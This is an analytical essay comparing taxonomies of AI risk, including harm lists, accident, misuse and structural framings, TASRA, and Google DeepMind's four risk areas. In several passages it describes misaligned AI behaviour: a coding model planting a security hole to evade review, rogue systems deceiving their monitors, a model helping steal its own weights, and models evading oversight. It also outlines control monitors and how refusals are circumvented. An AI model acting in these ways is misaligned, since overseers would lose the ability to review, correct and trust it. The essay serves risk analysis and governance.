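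Another reply is that naming a cause too early can hide shared responsibility. If an investigator writes "officer error" on the first day, people may stop asking who trained the officer and who bought the software. That label seems natural in Kentucky, since Osorio's complaint says the department's own policy treats matches only as leads. But *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that a false-arrest suit in Reno, Nevada, raises questions about officers' training, false matches and reliance on private security systems. In Florida, a man is suing several agencies over one arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

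This is a good reason to leave the cause open at first, but someone still needs to record it later. Otherwise, a regulator could count false arrests for years without learning how to prevent them.

### Harms without a record

Extinction and loss of control fit badly into these schemes, largely because of how the authors collected their material. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately focused on near-term risks and documented harms. Derczynski and colleagues wrote cards only for risks with a documentable harm. Shelby and colleagues' review could include harms that had not happened yet, but search terms such as "allocative harm" were unlikely to find much writing on human extinction.

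The list for the general public includes extinction in its definition of "loss of life", so an annotator would use the same entry for extinction and for the death of one pedestrian.

Loss of control is harder to place. Shelby and colleagues have an entry called "loss of agency or control", but their example is a photo app that distracted someone at work by showing them a picture of their dead mother. Also, an AI system that has escaped human control may not have hurt anyone yet. Its escape is a hazard, so a strict list of harms would include only the harm that might follow from it.

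Incident records also tend to miss slower harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that researchers write about with 869 real incidents, using a language model to sort the incidents. Fewer than 15 percent of the incidents matched researchers' concerns about governance, society and human agency. We can't tell from this figure whether researchers worry too much about these risks, because harms that build up without any single incident would hardly show up in a collection of incidents.

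A field for severity would help with part of this. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 harms and proposes recording the type of victim, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Khan and Prithula checked the list against real incidents and 16 works of science fiction.

Such fields, plus one for the number of victims, would clearly distinguish extinction from a single death. They would also distinguish an arrest that police correct within an hour from that of Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail because of a false facial recognition match. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. *False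 FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) notes that her complaint, like Osorio's, alleges that police had no corroborating evidence.

However, severity has to be rated for each event rather than for a whole category. Khan and Prithula rank categories by how irreversible their harms are and place political and legal harms eighth out of eleven, even though they point out that a mistaken arrest may be over quickly while exile can last for decades. Severity is also partly a moral judgement. They say irreversibility matters a great deal to utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and much less to deontologists, who judge them by duties.

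Extinction would get the highest possible values in the severity field, which would put it at the top of the list. But the field would not show how likely extinction is or how it could come about, and most of the disagreement is about those two questions. A regulator can estimate the risk of false arrest by counting cases. Human extinction has never happened, and that record is compatible with very different probabilities. Any estimate has to come from reasoning about the pathway: which system could cause extinction, who or what would direct it, and what might stop it.

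## Accidents, misuse and structure: sorting catastrophes by cause

People who write about AI catastrophes mostly sort them by source. For some years the usual categories were accidents and misuse. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system, for example when its designers give it the wrong objective.

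In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), both affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse misses a great deal. They kept the two categories but said both tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers who look only at that step will think of ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The causes often go back much further, and it may be better to intervene earlier.

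Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI. From the misuse and accident perspectives, the harm would be much less likely if one person were different, such as a malicious person with other motives or less access, or a more careful engineer. From the structural perspective, changing one person would often leave the risk about the same, because other people face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

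### The brake on Uber's car

One of their examples is an early 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

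So better vision software would not have saved the victim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but those engineers would have worked under the same pressures. They recommend regulation and liability rules that every company knows about and has to follow. Regulation is harder between countries because no authority stands above them all. An army may know that autonomous weapons are accident-prone and still adopt them because its adversaries' weapons react faster.

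The crash doesn't fit the avalanche comparison perfectly. Incentives explain why the engineers took the risk, but the pedestrian would probably have lived if one manager had ordered the brake back on. Google DeepMind's later paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

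Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example comes closer. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI gets good enough at sifting surveillance data to locate submarines and missile launchers, a government may fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. In this scenario, nobody has misused AI and no AI system has malfunctioned, and the war itself might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

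### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave competition its own category. The three worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They divide catastrophic risks into four sources:

| Source | Kind of cause | How a catastrophe could happen | Some of their remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
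| AI race | Environmental or structural | Companies or armies deploy unsafe systems because their rivals might | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A laboratory leaks a dangerous model or suppresses its staff's warnings | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system pursues a flawed goal, seeks power and deceives the people monitoring it | Research on control, keeping AI out of the riskiest uses |

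They say they chose these four as "risk sources that warrant intervention", and each chapter ends with suggestions for reducing the risk it covers. The division also matches four kinds of cause, for which they cite an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They think controlling rogue AIs requires mostly technical work, while social measures can do more against the other three.

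Terrorists and rogue AIs can act, and a laboratory can leak a model, but the AI race causes harm only by changing what someone else does. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless call all four "proximate causes". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use almost the same four pathways, but they note that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms, such as weaker testing or earlier deployment, rather than starting the trouble itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats competition as an amplifier of other risks, which is probably more accurate. Still, a separate heading keeps readers from overlooking competition between developers, which had no entry among DeepMind's 21 risks.

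Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other by choosing between safe and unsafe options. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. Winners also tended to have played less safely than losers. But the participants were individual recruits, many of them from South Africa and Poland, playing a simplified game, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the same pressure acts on a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

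Some experts also find the mechanism plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who expects firms to release models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable, as car and chemical companies have done with their products. Another participant changed their scores after deciding that quite severe harms could result from cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy. These are opinions, though the first rests on a historical record.

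The evidence for organizational risks comes mostly from other industries. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares three technological disasters and concludes that organizations can drift toward failure without negligence or malice. On this argument, an AI company could complete all its safety procedures and still drift toward failure. If so, "accidental" is a slightly misleading label for this source of risk, since the final accident may come after years of ordinary decisions.

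### A tree of questions

Hendrycks and colleagues describe what they see as the main sources of catastrophe, so a reader can always ask whether there is a fifth. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a list with no gaps. They borrowed the idea of a fault tree, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. The engineer starts with the event to avoid and keeps dividing the possibilities until every case has a place. Critch and Russell start with harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, and then ask up to five questions:

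1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *willful indifference*.
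5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponization*.

In one of their invented stories, a technology company with over a billion users releases an email helper that suggests replies and privately explains the reasons for them. The helper learns from which suggestions people send, and people send more suggestions when it makes them nervous. So it increasingly warns users that their friends might be jealous or offended. After some years, many people are anxious and distrust each other.

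The answer to the tree's first question is yes, because one company made the helper. The company presumably expected a major impact, since it was giving the feature to a billion people, but it did not expect a substantial risk. The harm is therefore Type 3, and the last two questions don't need to be answered.

Now suppose that employees notice the problem but the managers keep the feature because it is profitable. The company expects the harm without intending it, which makes the case Type 4. Critch and Russell tell a similar story about a fictional company, X-corp, whose software wins users by getting them to create problems for each other. Worried employees complain, and one arranges an outside audit, but the software is so opaque that the auditors find no conclusive evidence. The harm in the two email stories could be the same, and only the company's knowledge differs. That difference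 matters to a court, but outside reviewers who can't read the managers' messages could easily disagree about whether a case is Type 3 or Type 4.

Critch and Russell based the tree on accountability because they think this helps people decide where to look for new risks and which policies might work. They admit that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

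Type 1 is partly a catch-all for harms that the other five types miss because no single creator exists, but it also covers real events. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Shelby and colleagues list a flash crash as a social system harm because of what it damages, while Critch and Russell put it under Type 1 because nobody in particular was responsible.

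### Krueger's objection to "accident" and "misuse"

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks it is harmful to divide existential risks ("x-risks") from AI, such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse (*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, 2023). He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects something in between, where somewhat selfish people accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI "structural", like climate change.

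Other researchers replied that the words have different connotations for them. John Wentworth associates "accident" with industrial accidents, where the risk was often obvious and nobody dealt with it. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" is the word that seems to clear everyone of blame. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who think only of careless developers may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and ignore the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

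Steven Byrnes defended the distinction for a different reason. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, kills everyone, the people who switched it on either wanted that or did not. Byrnes finds that newcomers often assume a warning about AI must be about the first case, even after hearing many times that it is about the second. Researchers therefore need a way to tell the two cases apart.

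But Byrnes agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. Suppose two countries at war each tell an AGI to win, both systems obey, and the fighting kills everyone on both sides. Both systems have behaved as their designers intended, and neither government has to be malicious. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, likewise object that this division neglects structural risks.

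Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, rather than to the words themselves. That objection is convincing, but Krueger's further claim, that the distinction is hardly ever useful, is much weaker. Another commenter, zeshen, compared AI to guns. Preventing an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop takes safety procedures on film sets, preventing a school shooting takes better laws and security, and preventing a war takes better international relations. Someone choosing between such measures does need to know whether the harm was deliberate.

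### What "structural risk" means

Krueger's claim that most existential risk is structural also depends on the meaning of "structural". Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, found that people were using "structural risk" for several different ideas:

- *A perspective.* Someone examines how incentives contribute to a risk, whatever else causes it.
- *AI risks with structural causes.* Incentives lead people to build or use AI dangerously, as at Uber.
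- *"Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI.* AI changes the incentives, and the harm itself may not involve AI, as in the nuclear example. Another case is AI that makes large companies more efficient and so leads to monopolies.

If structural risk is a perspective, people can view any risk this way, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the risk from AI is structural. The question does make sense if structural risks are those with structural causes, but these can also be accidents or misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the Uber crash as partly an accident. They also mention researchers who have career incentives to publish language models, which other people then use for disinformation. These incentives are a structural cause, but the disinformation is misuse.

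Some of their cases could happen without malice or incompetence. For example, capable and well-meaning people might gradually hand over control to AI systems because anyone who refused would fall behind economically or militarily.

So Krueger may well be right that incentives contribute to most of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But Krueger's post doesn't establish the much stronger claim that malice and technical failure contribute little. The post argues, for example, that even Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories of AI doom are full of races and teams that cut corners, but the catastrophes in those stories also depend on the AI going wrong.

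In a later comment, Clarke was less keen on the categories, writing that things can go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. One could call a risk structural if it came mostly from incentives, but it isn't clear what "mostly" means. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) builds on Clarke's division and adds a third category for feedback loops, in which technology and incentives keep changing each other. Kilian concedes that it is hard to tell which came first.

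Another comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggests borrowing a scale from law. It runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness (the person knew there was a chance of harm) and negligence (the person should have known), to accidents that nobody could have expected. This seems better than a choice between "accident" and "misuse", since Krueger's selfish developers would fall somewhere in the middle. But the scale only grades what individuals knew and wanted, so it does little to explain why a whole industry is reckless.

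### A rushed release

A single case is the easiest way to see whether these categories exclude each other. Suppose an AI company hears that a rival will launch a new model in two weeks. The company's own model is very good at finding security holes in software. It has been trained to refuse to help attackers, but a tester reports that the refusals are easy to get around. Fixing this would take a month. The managers release the model at once and plan to fix it later. A criminal gang gets around the refusals and uses the model to shut down the computers of 300 hospitals.

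The gang's attack is misuse. The model also behaved in a way its developers did not intend, which is an accident in the sense used by Amodei and colleagues. Competition determined the launch date, so there is also a structural cause. All three of Clarke's reasons are present if we count releasing a model with a known flaw as incompetence.

In the scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues, the attack belongs under three of the four sources: malicious use, AI race and organizational risks. They describe a similar overlap in a chapter on how the risks interact, where they imagine a race that leads a company to spend less on information security. Someone then leaks one of the company's models, and a malicious person gets hold of it.

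Critch and Russell's tree gives a single answer, since each question has only two branches. The company is a unified creator and expected its model to have a major impact. If the managers understood the tester's report, they expected a substantial risk, and the attack is Type 4. If the report never reached them, the attack is Type 3. If the company had released the model as a minor research prototype, the attack might be Type 2, which includes the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype".

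One could also argue for Type 5, criminal weaponization. The tree's questions are about the AI's creators, and the gang did not create the model. But Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 also covers criminals who repurpose other people's technology, for instance by putting explosives on delivery drones. A reviewer who treats the gang as a creator because it turned the model into a weapon will therefore choose a different type from one who starts with the company. The types are mutually exclusive only if reviewers first agree whose intentions to consider.

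Overlap is a minor defect if the purpose is to find remedies. The police could have arrested the gang, an outside auditor could have stopped the release, or a law could have required both companies to finish testing before launch. Any one of these might have prevented this attack. They differ in how well they would prevent later ones, because other gangs exist and other companies face the same pressure. The law might prevent the most, though it would not stop a gang from using a model built in another country.

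Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many such schemes and calls their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from humans or AI, and whether it involves one agent or several. This allows a fuller description, but it doesn't settle whose intentions to consider. The gang meant to do harm and the company did not, so a reviewer would have to rate the intent of each separately.

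### Who could act and who gets hurt

Although these schemes overlap, they would help someone investigating the hospital attack. They direct attention to the gang, the managers and whoever could have set rules for both companies, and to what each of them wanted or feared.

However, none of the source categories cover what happened to the patients. "Malicious use" applies whether the attack delayed some appointments or killed people in intensive care, and whether the gang hit hospitals at random or mainly poor ones with old software. Chin's "reach" dimension covers whether harm spreads beyond the people directly involved, but it doesn't distinguish between groups of victims. Chin also rates the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", which is strange because most of the victims would be bystanders.

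Critch and Russell's Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, is a source category that includes very different harms. In one of their stories, employers use a public algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, some turn to theft, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. In another, fully automated companies trade with each other until they no longer need people, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. The first story ends in discrimination against a minority, and the second possibly in human extinction. Critch and Russell describe the victims in each story, but the type alone doesn't identify them.

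Small harms are missing for a different reason. Critch and Russell ask their questions only about harm on the scale of a society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, so their taxonomy excludes a single false arrest. Chin's definition of catastrophic risk gives several million deaths as an example. These are choices about scope, like DeepMind's decision to leave out superintelligence, and sorting by source doesn't require them.

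Slow harms get a surprising amount of attention. Kilian is concerned about the gradual erosion of trust and of people's ability to make their own decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki include the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation, which could happen as people delegate more and more to AI, without any single disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that disinformation, concentrated power and automation already cause harm and could grow into catastrophes, so ignoring them makes no practical sense.

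Even so, these schemes usually include a slow harm because of what it might lead to. Deskilling counts if it is a step towards humanity being unable to manage without machines, but not if it only makes some programmers worse at their jobs. Companies may have little reason to address the harms these schemes leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

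## Google DeepMind's four risk areas and the argument from mitigation

Rohin Shah and 29 co-authors from Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. The paper sorts risks by cause so that a company building AI can turn them into work for its staff. Co-author Allan Dafoe had argued in 2019 for adding structural risks to the categories of accidents and misuse. The paper keeps misuse and structural risks but splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes, making four areas.

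Google DeepMind's researchers plan for AI systems that match or beat 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030.

| Area | Definition | Question that sets it apart | One of the authors' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Did the user want the harm? | A hacker gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure |
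| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Did the system "know"? | A coding model that earned rewards for getting its code deployed plants a security hole, so that it can deploy more code without review |
| Mistakes | A short series of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know it would | Did the cause lie outside the system? | An AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
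| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems | Would changing one person or one system have prevented it? If not, the risk is structural | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, until humanity gradually loses control |

"Knowingly" has an unusually wide meaning here. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or its training. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason, just as people can't always report their unconscious biases. A program that rejects loan applicants from minority groups more often is therefore misaligned, even without any plan or intent to harm them.

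Reasons outside the system are extrinsic and lead to mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so.

Under these definitions, the methotrexate poisoning is probably misalignment, since the blended schedules came from the training data. If the chatbot had recommended a normal weekly dose because nobody had told it that the patient's kidneys were failing, the overdose would have been a mistake. But the boundary is not firm. Google DeepMind's present-day example of a mistake is an AI system that took a joke seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. The joke was in text that the system had read, so one could also call the cause of the error intrinsic.

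The boundary of the structural risk category is also unclear. The chapter on risk areas adds that the cause of a structural risk extends over a long time, so people in principle have plenty of time to counteract it. The flash crash of 2010 is hard to classify because it had no single culprit but was over within minutes.

### The argument for sorting by mitigation

The authors' reason for this division comes down to three steps:

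1. Risks belong together when similar measures would prevent them.
2. Which measures work depends on abstract features of the case, such as who, if anyone, means harm.
3. A developer should therefore sort by those features, and not by domains such as cyberattack or loss of human control.

Sorting risks by source is attractive because the same harm can need different defences depending on its source. If a criminal asks a model to write malware, the model can refuse and the company can close the criminal's account. Neither defence works if a model starts an attack that nobody asked for, because no user is involved. A single heading for cyberattacks would hide that difference. It would also separate the criminal from a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, although refusals and checks on users work against both.

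Grouping risks by the measures that address them is sound, but the principle doesn't specify whose measures count. A hospital needs the same backups and paper records against ransomware whether the attacker is a gang or a runaway model, so "cyberattack" is the right heading for the hospital. Shah and colleagues include one such measure themselves, using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, under the name of societal readiness. Patches work against any attacker but not against a pathogen. The four areas therefore group risks by the measures a developer can take, and other people who apply the same principle may get different categories.

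Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling models with dangerous abilities, gives good support to the claim that safety measures depend on who means harm. Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. It requires safeguards against misalignment both before external release and for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage without being released.

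Many other measures work whether a person or the model intends harm. Securing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stops thieves from taking them and running a copy, and it also stops the model from copying itself out. Proof that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is reassuring whether the danger is a terrorist or the model itself. Shah and colleagues use this argument, called an "inability" safety case, against both misuse and misalignment, though they warn that it may soon stop applying to misalignment.

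Intent doesn't separate all four areas either. The paper's diagram describes misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", which suits the coding model but not the loan program. Misalignment and mistakes differ in where the reason for the harm lies. If it lies in the model, overseers with all the model's information could in principle catch it. That information would not help with a new chemical compound if neither the model nor any person had predicted its destructive properties. Such cases call for careful testing, or for a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect. The argument is therefore stronger if its second step is that the measures depend on whether the reason for the harm lies in the user, the model, the surroundings or the relations between many actors.

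Google DeepMind drops domains only at the top level of its classification. Its work on misuse goes domain by domain, because testing whether a model can help an amateur with a pathogen has little in common with testing whether it can find unknown software flaws. The company also ranks biological risks above chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, largely because attack is easier than defence, diseases spread and the barrier to entry is fairly low.

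### A developer who means harm

Shah and colleagues say the four areas are "not a categorization" because they overlap and leave gaps. Their example of an overlap is a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They expect that combining measures from the overlapping areas will usually work.

The Google DeepMind paper gives no example of a gap in its four areas, but there is a large one. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer did not intend. Suppose a government trains a model to hunt down its opponents, and the model does so. This isn't misuse as the paper defines it, because the user and the developer want the same thing. It isn't misalignment or a mistake, because the model is doing what its developer intended. It isn't a structural risk either if another ruler would not have given the order. Critch and Russell classify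 this case as state weaponization.

The omission is understandable in a company's plan for its own models, but it limits how much of the scheme others can adopt. Google does consider individual employees who might misuse a model. Its 2026 framework concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough protection against them for now.

### Two programs and two exclusions

The division determines which risks get a research program. The program for misuse aims to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. Researchers work out how someone could do severe damage with a model and set a threshold of ability at which this becomes realistic. They then test the model with multiple-choice questions, practical tasks and trials that measure whether people do better with its help. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer trains it to refuse, monitors its users, limits access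 to vetted customers and secures the model's weights. Finally, a "red team" tries to break these defences. Its members get advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in much more effort than the team does.

The program for misalignment has two lines of defence. First, developers try to train the model to pursue the right goals, which is hard once its answers are too advanced for people to judge. One proposal is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. For the second line of defence, developers assume that training has failed. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can access, and have a monitor that uses little compute pass suspicious outputs to a more capable monitor.

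Shah and colleagues propose no program for mistakes, arguing that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should do the same for AI. Defences built to withstand a deliberate attacker should usually stop an accidental error too. They see two main exceptions: an AI scientist that invents something terrible without realising it, and military uses, where competition may push armies to deploy AI despite the risks.

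None of this follows from the sorting principle, which groups risks without determining which ones deserve attention. Google DeepMind sets mistakes aside because it judges them unlikely to be catastrophic. That judgement is reasonable as long as people keep using the safety engineering, which Uber's engineers failed to do when they turned off the emergency brake.

The principle of grouping risks by shared measures counts against having a structural risks area at all. Google DeepMind writes that each of these risks often requires "a bespoke approach". If so, the risks don't share measures, and by the company's own rule they don't belong together. The area seems to collect risks left over from the other three, including AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that keeps dictators in power, and the question of how to treat AI systems that might be conscious.

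Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them, since they often require new norms or institutions. They acknowledge that this choice reflects who wrote the paper and its technical focus. They call governance "equally if not more important" and note that if one developer adds safeguards and the others don't, attackers can switch to a less secure system. Even their misuse program therefore depends on a structural problem that they don't address.

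### How alignment could help misusers

Separate programs work well only if progress in one doesn't make the other's problem worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques probably increase the risk of misuse. They are concerned with future AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Such a system may take power for itself if it is misaligned, because power is useful for nearly any goal, but a small group of people can also use a system aligned with them to take power. Alignment helps them carry out a long and complicated plan because it makes the system reliably do what they want.

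They then look at how particular techniques could contribute:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models more helpful and honest, and a helpful, honest model is also better at explaining how to make a weapon. Training for harmlessness pulls the other way, but users often get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it.
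- Constitutional AI replaces the human raters with a language model. Its developers acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.
- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make a model more honest, or less.

The danger also depends on access. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get around its refusals, but retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity usually requires the weights. Designers have the most access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, and this is the case that falls between DeepMind's four areas.

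They don't think the tradeoff is inevitable. A system aligned with the interests of everyone would not serve one group against the rest, and a very capable system might resist misuse if that were one of its goals. They also accept that their conclusion is speculative and doesn't justify giving up on alignment, and that they examined only a few techniques.

The argument is convincing as a comparison between alignment and no alignment, since a model that ignores instructions is of little use to a terrorist. It applies less well to the next piece of alignment research. Companies would train their models to follow instructions anyway to sell them, so the research adds to the risk only if it gives someone control they would not otherwise have had.

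Shah and colleagues hope that developers will learn to align models with arbitrary training targets. They think this would help with structural risks, because regulators could then hold models to loosely worded standards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about this kind of control, because a dictator could also choose the target.

A developer that sorts risks by source can still guard against such side effects, but someone has to check how each measure affects the other risk areas. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy already warned that a risk's origin is an imperfect guide to reducing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that every technical paper on alignment should briefly assess whether its technique could help malicious people, and that safety tests should cover misuse by designers and by people who steal the model, as well as by users.

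### Measures that help with several risks

Security for model weights reduces both misuse and misalignment risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are also hopeful about research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. A robust model is harder to trick into helping a criminal, and robustness doesn't give anyone new control over its goals. But if developers choose the goals badly, a perfectly robust model will stick to those as well.

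They are more optimistic about governance. They argue that slowing the race between developers should reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse, as should independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and rules that make companies check who their customers are. They call such measures "uniform improvements". Their case is plausible, although it rests on the lack of any clear reason why these measures would backfire rather than on data.

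Some policies reduce risk in some ways and increase it in others. If a company publishes a model's weights, independent researchers can study its safety, and power is less concentrated in a few companies. But criminals get the weights too, and nobody can make sure that every copy stays aligned.

Slowing a race addresses a structural risk, the area that Shah and colleagues set aside. If it also makes misuse, misalignment and mistakes less likely, that area may contain some of the most widely useful measures.

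### Severe harm as an entry test

The four areas apply to harm from AI in general, but Google DeepMind plans only for *severe harm*, defined as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It leaves the exact threshold to society, but human extinction is clearly above it and any harm that happens regularly is below it. A self-driving car crash doesn't count, because crashes with human drivers regularly kill people. The methotrexate poisoning and the false arrests would not count either.

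So a source-centered scheme starts with a question about how severe the harm would be. Severity also matters later, since mistakes get no program mainly because they are unlikely to be severe. But the test covers only the scale of the damage, not its kind or its victims.

Google DeepMind also justifies the test by mitigation. For most risks, it recommends releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Nobody can do that with a catastrophe, so severe risks need precautions before there is clear evidence. This is a good reason to treat severe risks separately. It also shows that the argument from mitigation favours sorting by harm rather than by source when the size of a harm changes what people should do about it.

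### Changes to Google's scheme

Google has never built its safety rules on all four areas. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published two months before the paper, had two main risk headings, misuse and deceptive alignment (a model that hides its real goals). The September 2025 version had three sets of thresholds, for misuse, misalignment, and machine learning research and development. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the paper, presented that version as an expansion of the company's risk domains.

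Version 3.1, of April 2026, merged the last two sets, returning to two kinds of risk. It was the latest version on Google DeepMind's published list, and was still the newest in September according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In this version, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation are domains within misuse. Mistakes have no heading, and structural risks appear only as one of the ways AI that speeds up AI research could lead to severe harm. Google still refers readers to the 2025 paper for its safeguards.

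Research and development is an odd category to place beside misalignment, because it is an ability rather than a source of harm. A model reaches the highest threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Such a model could worsen misuse, misalignment and structural risks at the same time. Google recommends much stronger security for it than for models that cross the misuse thresholds, since a thief could use it to build far more powerful systems.

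The 2026 version also lowered the threshold for inclusion by adding "tracked" levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", such as harm from smaller chemical or biological attacks. One of these levels applies to models that can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

The headings have also moved closer to sorting by harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the new model under "Misuse" and "Loss of Control". Shah and colleagues had given loss of human control as one of their two examples of how not to sort risks.

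## The MIT AI Risk Repository: a cross-tabulation of causes and harms

Google's two newest headings mix a cause, misuse, with an outcome, loss of control. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) records cause and outcome separately for each of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks (lists and classifications of AI risks). Six of its ten authors work at FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

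The journal *Patterns* published the article in March 2026. The first version of the database came out in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and the team has enlarged it three times since.

### Collecting the risks

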